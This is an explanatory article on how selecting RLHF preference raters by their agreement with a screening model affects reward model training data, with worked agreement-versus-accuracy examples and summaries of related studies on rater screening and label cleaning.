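# How selecting raters by agreement with a model changes reward model training data

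## What does it mean to select raters by agreement with a model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI assistants on people's judgments of their responses. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt and record which is better, and each choice is called a preference label. Developers train a reward model on these labels to score responses, then use the scores to train another model, usually the assistant. Raters differ in care and skill, and one way to check them is to have a separate screening model label the same pairs. Developers then keep, drop or down-weight each rater according to how often the rater's choices match the screening model's.

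### From one choice to a reward score

Suppose a prompt asks for the original price of a shirt that costs $80 after a 20% discount. Anyone can check that the answer is $100, since 80 is four fifths of 100. One response gives $100, with two lines of working. The other gives $96 because it adds 20% of 80 to 80, but its explanation is warm and well laid out. A rater who does the calculation picks the $100 response, while a rater in a hurry may pick the other for its tone and layout.

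The label holds only the prompt, the response the rater chose and the one the rater passed over, without the reason for the choice. A careful choice of the $100 response therefore looks the same in the data as a lucky one. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) points out that in all training on pairwise choices, the label does not record which principles the rater weighed or how.

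The reward model gives the $100 response a score r1 and the $96 response a score r2. Developers commonly link the scores to the labels through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the chance that one item beats another:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

The formula depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding five points to both doesn't change the result. It gives 50% for a gap of 0, about 73% for a gap of 1, about 88% for 2, and about 27% for −1. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that a rater will prefer the first response.

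Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data more probable. The penalty for each label is −log P, where P is the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. Suppose the reward model initially scores the $96 response one point above the $100 response. The penalty for a label favouring $100 is then 1.31, and it falls to 0.13 once the $100 response leads by two points. When many raters label the same pair, the best gap depends on how they split. If 70 out of 100 choose $100, the total penalty is lowest when the $100 response leads by 0.85 points; if 90 do, by 2.20 points. If most choose $96, the penalty is lowest when the $96 response leads, so the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher. Developers who change the set of raters therefore change the scores that the same responses receive.

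OpenAI's InstructGPT project is a well-documented example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and trained the reward model on those pairs. To test how much the result depended on the particular contractors, they split them into five groups, trained on four and tested on the one left out. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. Most of what the models learned carried over to the left-out group, though OpenAI had hired all the contractors after a screening test.

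### Cutting, weighting and filtering

To score a rater against the screening model, developers need a set of response pairs that both have labelled, preferably without the rater seeing the model's choices. The agreement rate, A, is the share of the rater's labels that match the model's. A rater who matches the model on 41 of 50 pairs has an A of 0.82, with a standard error of about 0.05 because the 50 pairs are a sample. A rater who picks at random will have an A near 0.5.

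Developers can use A in several ways. They can use it as an admission test before paid work begins, after which the rater labels freely. They can also compute it on the real work and remove raters whose rate falls too low. Both methods are hard cuts, and removing a rater discards all of that rater's labels, including the ones that matched the model. A softer method keeps every rater and multiplies each label's penalty in training by a weight that rises with the rater's A. The retained pool is the raters left after a cut, or all raters with their new weights.

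Label filtering uses the same comparison, but developers keep or drop each label according to whether it matches the model's choice on that pair, regardless of who gave it. An example with four invented raters shows how much the results can differ. Suppose the screening model prefers the $96 response and the weight is 2A − 1, which gives a rater at chance level no influence.

| Agreement rate | Rater's choice | Hard cut at 0.75 | Weight (2A − 1) | Label filtering |
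|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | $100 | keep | 0.72 | drop |
| 0.78 | $96 | keep | 0.56 | keep |
| 0.60 | $100 | drop | 0.20 | drop |
| 0.62 | $96 | drop | 0.24 | keep |

The hard cut leaves one label on each side. Weighting leaves $100 slightly ahead, by 0.92 to 0.80. Label filtering leaves two labels, both wrong. A rater who usually agrees with the model can still contradict it on the shirt, and that label counts, whereas strict label filtering removes every label that contradicts the model. Evidence about one procedure therefore doesn't automatically apply to the other, and much of the published work on cleaning preference data with a model is about single labels.

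*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), for example, used an independent reward model to check existing preference datasets, some labeled by people and some by GPT-4. In a non-negligible number of pairs, the reward model scored the rejected response higher. The researchers then built a new mixture from samples with good prompts and an ordering that the reward model supported. They call the other pairs potentially misaligned. The qualifier is needed because a conflict between a label and a reward model does not show which is wrong. In other pipelines, such as *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people and models curate the pairs together.

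### From the researchers' judgment to a model's

Developers need a standard to score raters against, and preference data rarely provides one. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) contrasts preference rating with image classification, where a picture of a cat has a true label. There is typically no true label for which of two responses is better, because people may legitimately prefer different things. Developers also cannot score individual raters by the finished model's performance, because it reflects all the raters' work combined and is known only late. The paper argues that some monitoring still seems necessary, because raters whom nobody checks will tend to save effort by answering at random.

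Developers have tried several ways to judge raters without an answer key. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, lists agreement among raters and agreement between raters and experts. It also describes a project that began with a group of "super-raters" who agreed closely with experts, then gradually expanded the group. *Users as Annotators* (2025) works with ordinary users, who have not been trained or vetted, and shows them responses from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should favour the stronger model more often, while casual ones may split evenly, so the method uses each user's choices to estimate how attentive they are. This is close to scoring people against a machine standard, but the standard is an assumption about which model is better overall, rather than a model's verdict on each pair.

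The InstructGPT project used its own researchers' judgment as the standard for selecting raters. According to the paper's appendix, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model responses by quality, and the researchers measured how often the candidates' labels matched their own. The researchers also graded candidates' written responses to delicate prompts on a scale of 1 to 7, and asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging and on comparisons, and 6 out of 7 for the written responses. Because self-assessment has no objective scale, the researchers made the final choice subjectively, from anonymised data. The team had about 40 contractors.

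The 75% cutoff is less lenient than it may sound, because it roughly matches how often OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another in earlier work on summaries, a narrower task (about 73%). Ouyang and colleagues report that the screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, against 77.3% for a separate group from the same vendors who had taken no screening test. The paper did not set this up as a test of the screen, and the difference could have other causes, but it doesn't support the idea that screening against the researchers made raters more alike.

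Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls this use of raters "extension". The raters stand in for the designers on cases the designers have no time to judge, so it makes sense to choose people who reproduce the designers' judgments and remove those who diverge too much. Raters may instead supply evidence about a fact or a community's views, or have a say in their own right as representatives of the public. Coyne argues that screening by agreement with the designers can defeat the purpose of those roles. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not filter raters on agreement for its main 2022 RLHF paper. It banned a few workers for very poor work, but hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would work about as well as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset.

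Selecting raters by agreement with a model means comparing their labels with a model's instead of the researchers'. Agreement is calculated the same way. The practical advantage is that a model can label every pair a rater sees, while researchers only have time to label a screening test. The InstructGPT researchers had written the instructions and wanted a model that followed their preferences, so a rater who disagreed with them on a pair was wrong for the project's purposes. A model's label doesn't have that authority, because it is only another attempt to find the right answer and is sometimes wrong. On contested pairs, it may also reflect priorities that people don't share. Buyl and colleagues compared GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human preferences in safety datasets and found a significant discrepancy in how the models and the people resolved conflicts between principles.

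### What developers and annotation companies disclose

Companies that manage annotation work for AI developers publicly describe using models to check it. Toloka's *LLM QA*, an undated company post, describes an agent built on a large language model (LLM) that checks every submission against each of the project's written criteria in turn and returns pass, fail or "unable to verify". The agent can open web pages and run code to do this. Annotators receive feedback as questions that lead them towards the error, and people handle the edge cases. These checks apply to submissions, and Toloka does not describe an agreement rate for each rater.

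SuperAnnotate's *From Self-QA to LLMs*, a documentation page, comes closer to describing selection by agreement with a model. It gives sample code for scoring annotators' work with an LLM or a ready-made reward model, and it shows how a customer can filter annotators by an average score. The score in that example measures the variety of word sequences in an annotator's texts, not agreement with a model's preferences. A customer could presumably combine the two functions, but the page does not mention anyone doing so.

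Removing raters is fairly common in published datasets, and the grounds vary. *Auto-Features* (2026) compared 44 annotator identities with an LLM and removed two, though its corpus describes car features and is not preference data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the team behind the Community Alignment dataset removed more than 350 preference annotators, relying instead on attention tests and audits of the reasons annotators gave for their choices. The team asked for a written reason on 28% of annotations and treated suspected use of AI tools to write those reasons as a ground for removal.

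It is unknown how widely developers of frontier models select preference raters by agreement with a model. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews public documents up to August 2025 for six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Almost all the useful detail on how developers hired and screened raters comes from reports published in 2022 and 2023. The survey found no further detail for GPT-4 and its successors, and none at all for Gemma and Qwen. Meta's Llama 2 report describes a multi-step assessment for annotators who wrote example responses, but it is unclear whether preference raters also took it. The survey records no laboratory that scores its preference raters against a model, but this is only weak evidence that laboratories don't do so, because the later documents hardly mention raters at all.

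### When the judge of the raters is the model to be improved

Unlike OpenAI's panel of researchers, a screening model may also be what the labels are meant to improve on. It may be the current version of the reward model, or the assistant that the next reward model will help train.

Researchers who test a metric sometimes guard against this kind of loop. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) compared two metrics with the verdicts of 46 human graders. A separate team handled recruitment and quality control behind an information barrier. It could exclude graders for failing attention checks or for low agreement with other graders, but not for any reason involving either metric, so neither metric influenced the choice of graders. The team excluded one person, and restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the main result only from 72.4% to 72.3%.

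Selection by agreement with a model removes that separation. If the screening model scores the $96 response higher, a better reward model needs to learn from labels that prefer the $100 response, but each such label lowers the agreement rate of the rater who gave it. One such label is unlikely to remove a good rater from the pool, but raters give thousands of labels, and the model may make the same mistake on many of the pairs. What happens to the training data, and to the reward model trained on it, when the model used to select raters is also the model to be improved?

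## What does a rater's agreement with a model measure?

How much the screening model's mistakes distort a rater's agreement rate depends on how often the model is wrong and how the rater judges those items. To calculate the distortion, we assume that every item (a prompt with two responses) has one correct answer, although real pairs often have none.

### Two kinds of accuracy

Let m be the screening model's accuracy, the share of items on which its choice is correct. If m is 0.8, then out of 100 items the model is right on 80 and wrong on 20. A rater may do better on one group than on the other, so describing a rater takes two numbers. The first, a_R, is the rater's accuracy on the items the model gets right. The second, a_W, is the rater's accuracy on the items the model gets wrong. Overall accuracy, p, is their average, weighted by the size of each group:

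p = m·a_R + (1 − m)·a_W

The agreement rate, A, has the same first term, because where the model is right, a rater matches it by being right too. Where the model is wrong, the rater can match it only by being wrong. With two responses there is only one wrong choice, so every mistake on these items is a match, and the rater makes one on a share 1 − a_W of them:

A = m·a_R + (1 − m)·(1 − a_W)

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the relation between the two:

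A = p + (1 − m)·(1 − 2a_W)

Agreement is therefore accuracy plus a term that depends on how often the rater is right on the items the model gets wrong. If the rater is right on half of those items, the term is zero and the agreement rate equals the accuracy. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives a four-item example. Two classifiers each get two items right, and the first is right on one of the two that the second gets wrong, so its accuracy and its agreement with the second are both 50%. The agreement rate overstates the rater's accuracy when a_W is below one half and understates it when a_W is above one half. The gap can be as large as 1 − m in either direction, or 20 percentage points when m is 0.8.

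Improving a rater's judgment can therefore raise or lower their agreement with the model. At m = 0.8, raising a_R by 10 points raises both accuracy and agreement by 8 points. Raising a_W by 10 points raises accuracy by 2 points but lowers agreement by 2, because the rater catches more of the model's mistakes.

The equation above matches one from earlier work on classifiers, with the rater and the screening model in place of the two classifiers. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell wrote the agreement rate of two classifiers as one minus the sum of their error rates, plus twice the rate at which both err on the same item. For given error rates, shared errors therefore raise the agreement rate. A single pair gives one equation with three unknowns, so the agreement rate alone is not enough to determine either classifier's accuracy. *The logic of NTQR evaluations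 of noisy AI agents* (2023) disputes the earlier paper's solution for independent errors, but accepts the equation for a pair.

### An expert, a follower and a careless rater

Three hypothetical raters show how much agreement with a model can differ from accuracy. The screening model is right on 80% of the items. The expert is right 90% of the time, both on the items the model gets right and on those it gets wrong. The follower is very accurate where the model is right and nearly always makes the same mistake where the model is wrong, perhaps because a warm tone and tidy layout influence both of their judgments. The careless rater is right 70% of the time on both groups of items.

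| Rater | a_R | a_W | Accuracy (p) | Agreement (A) | Cut at 0.70 | Cut at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | keep | drop |
| Follower | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.94 | keep | keep |
| Careless rater | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.62 | drop | drop |

Out of 100 items, the model gets 80 right and 20 wrong. The expert agrees with the model on 72 of the items it gets right and 2 of the items it gets wrong, for a total of 74. The follower agrees with the model on 76 of the items it gets right and 18 of the items it gets wrong, for a total of 94, and those 18 are all shared errors. A corrective label is a correct label on an item the model gets wrong. The expert gives 18 corrective labels per 100 items, and the follower gives 2.

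A cutoff of 0.70 drops only the careless rater, which is presumably what the developers wanted. A cutoff of 0.80 also drops the expert and keeps only the follower, who makes more than twice as many errors as the expert. Weighting the labels by agreement keeps all three raters but ranks them in the same order. With the weight 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate, the follower's labels count for 0.88 each, the expert's for 0.48 and the careless rater's for 0.24. A longer screening test doesn't help the expert, because more items only bring the expert's measured agreement rate closer to 0.74.

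### Why a perfect rater scores m

A rater who is always right has a_R = a_W = 1, so the second term of the agreement equation is zero and A = m. This rater agrees with the model on exactly the items the model gets right, so any cutoff above the model's accuracy excludes perfect raters. For example, if m = 0.8, a cutoff of 0.85 would exclude them but let the follower pass. Developers may not notice, because they usually don't know m. To measure it, they would need an answer key, and they used a model because they didn't have one.

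A rater's agreement with the model, A, also limits how accurate the rater can be. A perfect rater's agreement equals m, the model's accuracy. Each mistake removes one match if the model was right on that item and adds one if it was wrong. A rater with agreement A must therefore be wrong on at least |A − m| of the items, so their accuracy cannot exceed 1 − |A − m|. The follower's 0.94 is 14 points above m, so a rater with that score is right on at most 86% of items. A rater who always agrees with the model has an accuracy of exactly 0.80, the same as the model's.

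A high agreement rate still sets a useful lower limit on a rater's accuracy. At m = 0.8, a rater with an agreement rate of 0.94 has an accuracy of at least 0.74, because even a rater who makes all of the model's mistakes must be right on most of the other items to score that high. The expert's agreement rate of 0.74 is compatible with any accuracy from 0.54 to 0.94. A high cutoff therefore gives some protection to developers who mainly fear very poor raters, but it also excludes the best raters.

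Other fields that score people or tests against an imperfect reference have the same difficulty. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* explains that when a clinical study compares a new test with a reference test that is sometimes wrong, the apparent true positives include healthy people for whom both tests gave a false positive. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, used simulations to show that a highly accurate classifier can appear to have low accuracy when the reference contains errors. The size and direction of the bias depended on the kind of errors.

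### Do real experts agree less with models?

The expert and the follower are invented, but some real groups of experts agree with models less than other people do. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of responses to 25 prompts in their own field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs and agreed with the dietitians on 64% of overall preferences, with the psychologists on 60%, and with lay users recruited online on 80%. A cutoff of 0.70 would keep the average lay user and drop the average expert in both fields.

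The experts agreed with one another 73% of the time, so they weren't answering at random. Their written explanations suggest that some of the disagreements were the model's mistakes. Experts objected to misleading claims about carbohydrates and to a response that offered a diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms, while GPT-4 often overlooked harmful or inaccurate advice and tended to treat more detailed responses as clearer. The study was small, though, and it used GPT-4, which is now an old model. It also had no answer key, so nobody can calculate a_R and a_W from it.

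*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) made a larger comparison and found a much smaller gap. It used MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts label each pair of responses. Three open-weight LLMs agreed with the crowd's majority label more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. In the main analysis, which Jha had fixed in advance, the gap shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and its range of uncertainty reached zero for two of the three models. The gap was smallest for the models with the most consistent verdicts. The two experts on an item also disagreed about half the time, which makes the expert majority an unreliable standard. The result fits the idea that agreement with a model can favour the less expert group, but it is weak evidence that experts were right where the models were wrong.

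Jha also found that swapping the order of the two responses reversed the models' verdicts on 24% to 45% of items, depending on the model. If developers show the screening model each pair in only one order, some of a rater's matches and mismatches with it will depend on which response came first.

### The same rater on easy and hard items

A rater's score also depends on which items the rater receives, because m is part of the agreement equation. Suppose developers give out one batch of easy items, where the model is right 95% of the time, and one batch of hard items, where it is right 60% of the time. Each rater's a_R and a_W stay as they were.

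| Rater | Accuracy, easy items | Agreement, easy items | Accuracy, hard items | Agreement, hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Follower | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Careless rater | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The expert does equally good work on both batches but scores 28 points lower on the hard one. A careless rater given the easy items (0.68) outscores an expert given the hard ones (0.58). Annotation companies that send the most difficult prompts to specialists would create this comparison. The follower's accuracy drops by 30 points on the hard batch, but their score hardly changes.

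Real specialists probably also make more mistakes on hard items, which is a separate reason for a low score. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the person, and passing conditions such as tiredness or distraction. Developers who select raters are trying to measure the stable tendencies, but an agreement rate combines all three with the screening model's own errors. Some statistical models of crowdsourced labels estimate each item's difficulty and each rater's skill together, whereas a simple agreement rate weights every item equally.

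The clearest evidence on difficulty comes from political science. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) each independently classified texts from 14 published studies, using the same written instructions as 13 LLMs. They answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a campaign message attacked an opponent, so the labels were not preference labels. They held out one of the three human coders at a time and called a text clear if the other two agreed on it and ambiguous if they didn't. In the seven studies where the coders were more consistent, the LLMs agreed with the held-out coder on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the other seven, the figures were about 81% and 65%.

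Nakamura and colleagues then recruited five subject experts for two of the studies. Each expert labelled 20 texts, 10 on which the LLMs agreed most and 10 on which they agreed least. Crowd workers labelled the same texts.

| Pair of groups | Agreement, easy texts | Agreement, hard texts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with LLMs | 0.895 | 0.564 |
| Crowd workers with LLMs | 0.683 | 0.566 |
| Experts with each other | 0.933 | 0.600 |

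The experts and the crowd workers differ by 21 points in their agreement with the LLMs on the easy texts, but don't differ on the hard texts. The design explains part of this, because nobody can match most of the models on a text where the models are split almost evenly. It doesn't directly explain why agreement among the experts also falls, since that figure doesn't involve the LLMs' answers. The sample is also very small, with 20 texts from each of two studies.

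Nakamura and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to ambiguity in the texts and the coding rules, rather than assuming that the people or the models were wrong. When they rewrote the instructions for one study, agreement among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance level. If this explanation is right, many hard items have more than one defensible answer, and a_W has no clear meaning for them. Raters who receive more of these items will get lower agreement rates, however carefully they work.

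### Correcting for chance

Developers may report Cohen's kappa instead of the raw agreement rate. Kappa is the amount by which two labellers' agreement exceeds the level expected by chance, given how often each picks each option, divided by the gap between chance and complete agreement. It is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

If the pipeline shuffles the responses, so that the rater and the model each pick the first one about half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa equals 2A − 1. Kappa is then 0.88 for the follower, 0.48 for the expert and 0.24 for the careless rater, the same order as before. A perfect rater has a kappa of 0.60. Kappa corrects for matches that come from guessing, but the follower repeats the model's mistakes far more often than chance would produce, so most of those matches count as real agreement.

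Chance correction can also make scores depend on the mix of answers. In four of the studies that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, fewer than 14% of labels were positive. The coders agreed on more than 85% of texts in each study, but a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa stayed below 0.45. Shuffling the responses largely avoids this problem in preference data, but it doesn't correct errors in the reference, which affect other summary scores too. Foody showed that when the reference contained errors, a classifier no better than a coin toss could get a fairly high Matthews correlation coefficient, a popular measure of classification quality.

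Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) note in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that Cohen's kappa does not adjust for the accuracy of the two labellers. They describe an alternative, error consistency, which uses the same formula but replaces chance agreement with the agreement expected from two labellers of known accuracy who err independently. For the expert and the model, expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Their actual agreement is also 0.74, so their error consistency is 0. The careless rater's error consistency with the model is also 0, and the follower's is 0.82. The measure therefore separates the follower, who shares the model's mistakes, from the other two raters, but it doesn't distinguish the expert from the careless rater. Calculating it also requires the accuracy of both the rater and the model, and developers who knew each rater's accuracy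 could select on that directly.

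## When does scoring raters against a model improve the labels?

Selecting raters by agreement with a model works well when the raters' mistakes have nothing to do with the model's. Suppose a rater is equally accurate on the items the screening model gets right and the items it gets wrong, so that a_R and a_W are the same number, a. The agreement equation then becomes:

A = (1 − m) + (2m − 1)·a

For any one model, m is constant, so agreement changes linearly with a rater's accuracy. The slope is 2m − 1, which is positive if the model is right more than half the time. A model that is right on only 60% of items will therefore rank such raters in the correct order, even if they are all more accurate than it is. Developers can use the ranking without knowing m, but if they know it, they can also calculate each rater's accuracy. For example, when m is 0.8, an agreement rate of 0.74 means an accuracy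 of (0.74 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.90.

A weak model narrows the gaps between raters' scores, so developers need more labels to tell raters apart. The table compares a rater with an accuracy of 0.90 to one with an accuracy of 0.70. The last column gives the number of pairs each must label before the expected gap between their scores is twice its standard error.

| Model's accuracy (m) | Agreement, better rater | Agreement, worse rater | Pairs needed |
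|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (an answer key) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 30 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 42 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 119 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 1,230 |

Scoring raters against an answer key takes the fewest pairs, but preference data rarely has an answer key. Scoring them against a model may be feasible even if it takes 1,230 pairs, because raters often give thousands of labels.

When errors are independent, selection also improves the labels on items the model gets wrong. Suppose half the raters have an accuracy of 0.90 and the other half pick at random. Of 100 labels they give on such items, 70 are correct and 30 are wrong. Dropping the random half leaves 45 correct and 5 wrong, which raises the share of correct labels from 70% to 90%, so the reward model learns to favor the right responses by a wider margin. Selection works on these items because developers can identify the careful raters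 from their work on other items. However, the number of correct labels falls from 70 to 45 unless developers pay the remaining raters to replace the lost work.

### Catching careless raters with a low cutoff

The argument for scoring raters against a model is strongest for raters who don't read the responses. Someone who clicks at random agrees with any model on about half the pairs, whether the model is right on 60% of them or 99%. If the pipeline shuffles the responses, a rater who always picks the left one also agrees about half the time. A rater who deliberately picks the worse response agrees even less often.

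A low cutoff can remove careless raters while rejecting few careful ones. If the model's accuracy is 0.8 and the cutoff is 0.60, a random clicker passes a 50-pair test about 10% of the time, while a rater whose accuracy is 0.90 on all items fails about 1% of the time. With 200 pairs, the clicker passes about 0.3% of the time and the good rater almost never fails. But the cutoff must be well below the model's accuracy. If the model's accuracy were 0.6, the good rater's expected agreement with it would be 0.58, and they would fail the 50-pair test more often than not.

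How much this improves the data depends on how many careless raters earlier checks have missed. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, tested this on pairwise comparisons. They multiplied the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a competence value for each worker, β:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(r1 − r2)))

A β of 1 describes an ideal worker, 0 a worker who clicks at random, and −1 a worker who reverses the right answers. The algorithm alternates between estimating β and estimating item scores. It raises a worker's β when the items they chose have higher scores than the ones they rejected, then recalculates the scores, giving more weight to workers whose β is far from zero. An adversary's choices are useful too, because a negative β reverses them. The model that workers are compared with is a list of item scores estimated from their own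 choices.

In the larger of two real datasets, 4,091 workers had judged which of two faces was older, and the people's real ages served as the answer key. The dataset's makers had already removed workers who failed easy test pairs. With those workers gone, estimating competence raised the share of pairs ordered correctly only from 79.01%, under the plain Bradley-Terry model, to 79.21%. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, up to 44% of the workforce, the plain model's rankings got substantially worse, while the methods that estimate competence stayed much more accurate. In a smaller dataset on the difficulty of reading passages, the gain was about 1.5 points without any simulated spammers. That dataset's makers did not specify how they handled spammers.

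A low cutoff won't catch every kind of low effort. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang et al., 2025) studies crowd workers who submit an LLM's answers as their own. If the screening model is the same LLM, or makes similar choices, these workers will have agreement rates close to 1. The paper's alternative score measures how strongly workers' answers correlate with one another after accounting for LLM labels the requester already has.

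### Model Bootstrapped EM

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, developed a way to score workers against a model when there is no answer key and each item has only one label. Their method adapts expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating each worker's skill. Ordinary EM starts from the majority vote. With one label per item, that label is the majority, so EM concludes that every worker is perfect. Model Bootstrapped EM uses a classifier's predictions instead of the vote:

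1. Train a classifier on the raw labels. If an item has several, each answer counts in proportion to its votes.
2. Run the classifier on the same items and treat its predictions as the truth.
3. For each worker, count how often they gave each label to items of each predicted class. These rates form the worker's confusion matrix, which records, for example, how often the worker calls a cat a dog.
4. Combine the labels on each item with the workers' confusion matrices to get the probability that each answer is correct.
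5. Train the classifier again, weighting each possible answer by its probability, then return to step 2.

Two rounds of training were enough in the experiments. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common and a worker who is right 90% of the time labels an image "cat". In the next round, the classifier trains on that image as 90% cat and 10% dog. A "cat" label from a worker who is right half the time gives an even split, which provides no useful information for training. If the 90% worker says "cat" and a 60% worker says "dog", the probability of a cat is 0.86.

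A classifier trained on poor labels can still identify poor workers. One simulation used ten kinds of image and gave each worker a 20% chance of being always right, while the rest guessed at random. On average, only 28% of the labels were correct, but the wrong ones were spread evenly over the other nine classes, with about 8% in each. The right label was therefore still the most common one for each kind of image, so a classifier could learn it. Workers who were always right would then agree with the classifier far more often than those who guessed. In simulations with one label per image, the method performed almost as well as a version that knew every worker's true confusion matrix.

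The method assumes that a worker's chance of a mistake may depend on an item's true class but not on the particular item. In shuffled preference data, where the only classes are "first is better" and "second is better", this roughly means a_R = a_W. A response that misleads most readers violates this assumption. The theory also assumes that some classifier of the chosen type could give the right answer on every item. If reward models of a given size could not distinguish a sound proof from one that is only plausible, for instance, some of their disagreements with careful raters would be due to the models' limits.

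Khetan and colleagues also asked whether a limited labelling budget is better spent on one label for each of many items or several labels for each of fewer items. By their error bound, one label per item is better if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time, given two equally common classes and a large enough dataset. Two workers with 82.5% accuracy and independent errors would agree on 71% of items, close to the 73% agreement among the contractors in the InstructGPT project. This comparison is rough, because people can agree on a preference even when there is no correct answer. In Khetan and colleagues' experiments, one label per item was best even with much less accurate workers.

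The test on real workers used MS-COCO, a set of photographs that had each been labeled by about nine workers, who marked which of 80 kinds of object it contained. The team trained a classifier on each of four versions of the labels and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of objects it found with the share of its detections that were right.

| Training labels | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.433 |
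| Ordinary EM | 0.447 |
| Model Bootstrapped EM | 0.451 |
| True labels | 0.512 |

The method closed 23% of the gap between the majority vote and the true labels, but ordinary EM closed 18% without using a classifier to score the workers. With nine labels per photograph, the workers' votes alone provide most of the information a model could add. The method's advantage over both majority vote and EM was larger with fewer labels per photograph.

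This screening model is trained on labels from the workers it scores, so its predictions reflect what most of them think, with individual variation smoothed out. That makes it good at finding the occasional careless worker. But if most workers make the same mistake on the same kind of item, the model will learn that mistake and give lower scores to workers who avoid it.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the older, vote-based approach to preference labels. They estimate each annotator's reliability and the most likely true preference for each pair, then reduce the training weight of pairs on which reliable annotators disagree. If five annotators are equally reliable, a 5–0 vote has a consistency score of 1 and a 3–2 vote has a score of 0.03. Even an evenly split pair keeps a training weight of one half. They report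 better results than standard training. They measure reliability against the annotators' own inferred consensus, so their results support weighting raters by reliability but don't test screening raters with a separate model.

### A separate LLM as the standard

*Auto-Features*, a corpus of car advertisements, screened its annotators against a separate LLM. The annotators read a phrase from an advert, such as "Alarm", and linked it to the matching entries in a list of about 16 features from that car's catalogue. Unlike most preference labels, these links usually have a correct answer.

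The team first tested the LLM on 1,301 items. Its kappa with the human annotators was 0.682, compared with 0.641 between two humans. The human-human figure comes from only 108 tasks that two people both did, so the team claimed only that the LLM was as reliable as one more annotator. The LLM then re-annotated all 5,440 items, and the team scored 44 annotator identities against its labels.

The team had decided in advance to flag an identity only if it agreed poorly with both the LLM and other annotators. Few people had worked on the same items, and the rule flagged nobody. The team then removed two identities based on the LLM comparison alone: a pilot session with a kappa of 0.03 on 6 items and an annotator with a kappa of 0.23 on 24 items.

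Scores from so few items are weak evidence, but the team also checked all 30 answers by hand. Both identities had repeatedly linked phrases to unrelated features, such as "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather-trimmed steering wheel. They had misread the task, so removing them was reasonable. The team replaced their answers with the LLM's.

Kappa between the humans and the LLM then rose from 0.687 to 0.693 across the corpus, while agreement among the humans didn't change. The rise is weak evidence that the labels improved, because replacing the answers that least match a model's with the model's own raises agreement even if the original answers were right. The manual review is better evidence, but it covers only about 0.6% of the items, all from the lowest scorers, so it can't show whether any high scorers were repeating the LLM's mistakes.

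The items also varied a lot in difficulty. In the 1,301-item test, the LLM's and the human's answers matched exactly 82% of the time when the human had linked no features, but only 14% of the time when the human had linked four or more. The team's audit found that people had often linked features that the advert only implied, or had made a mistake. An annotator with many items of this kind could get a low score for either reason.

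### When a confident model contradicts a label

Scoring raters against a model is more useful if the model is usually right when they disagree. The best evidence on this comes from work on single labels. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2025) used datasets in which people had judged whether one text was factually consistent with another. Four LLMs, each given four different prompts, labelled the same items. The probabilities they gave each answer were then averaged to produce a combined label and a confidence level for it.

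The LLMs' answers differed from between 17.5% and 39.4% of the existing labels in the four test sets. Two researchers then relabelled the disputed items without seeing either answer and discussed the cases on which they differed. They found mistakes in 6.2% to 21.2% of the original labels. These figures imply that the LLMs were right in slightly under half of the disputes. When the LLMs' confidence was above 95%, more than two thirds of the disputed labels were human errors.

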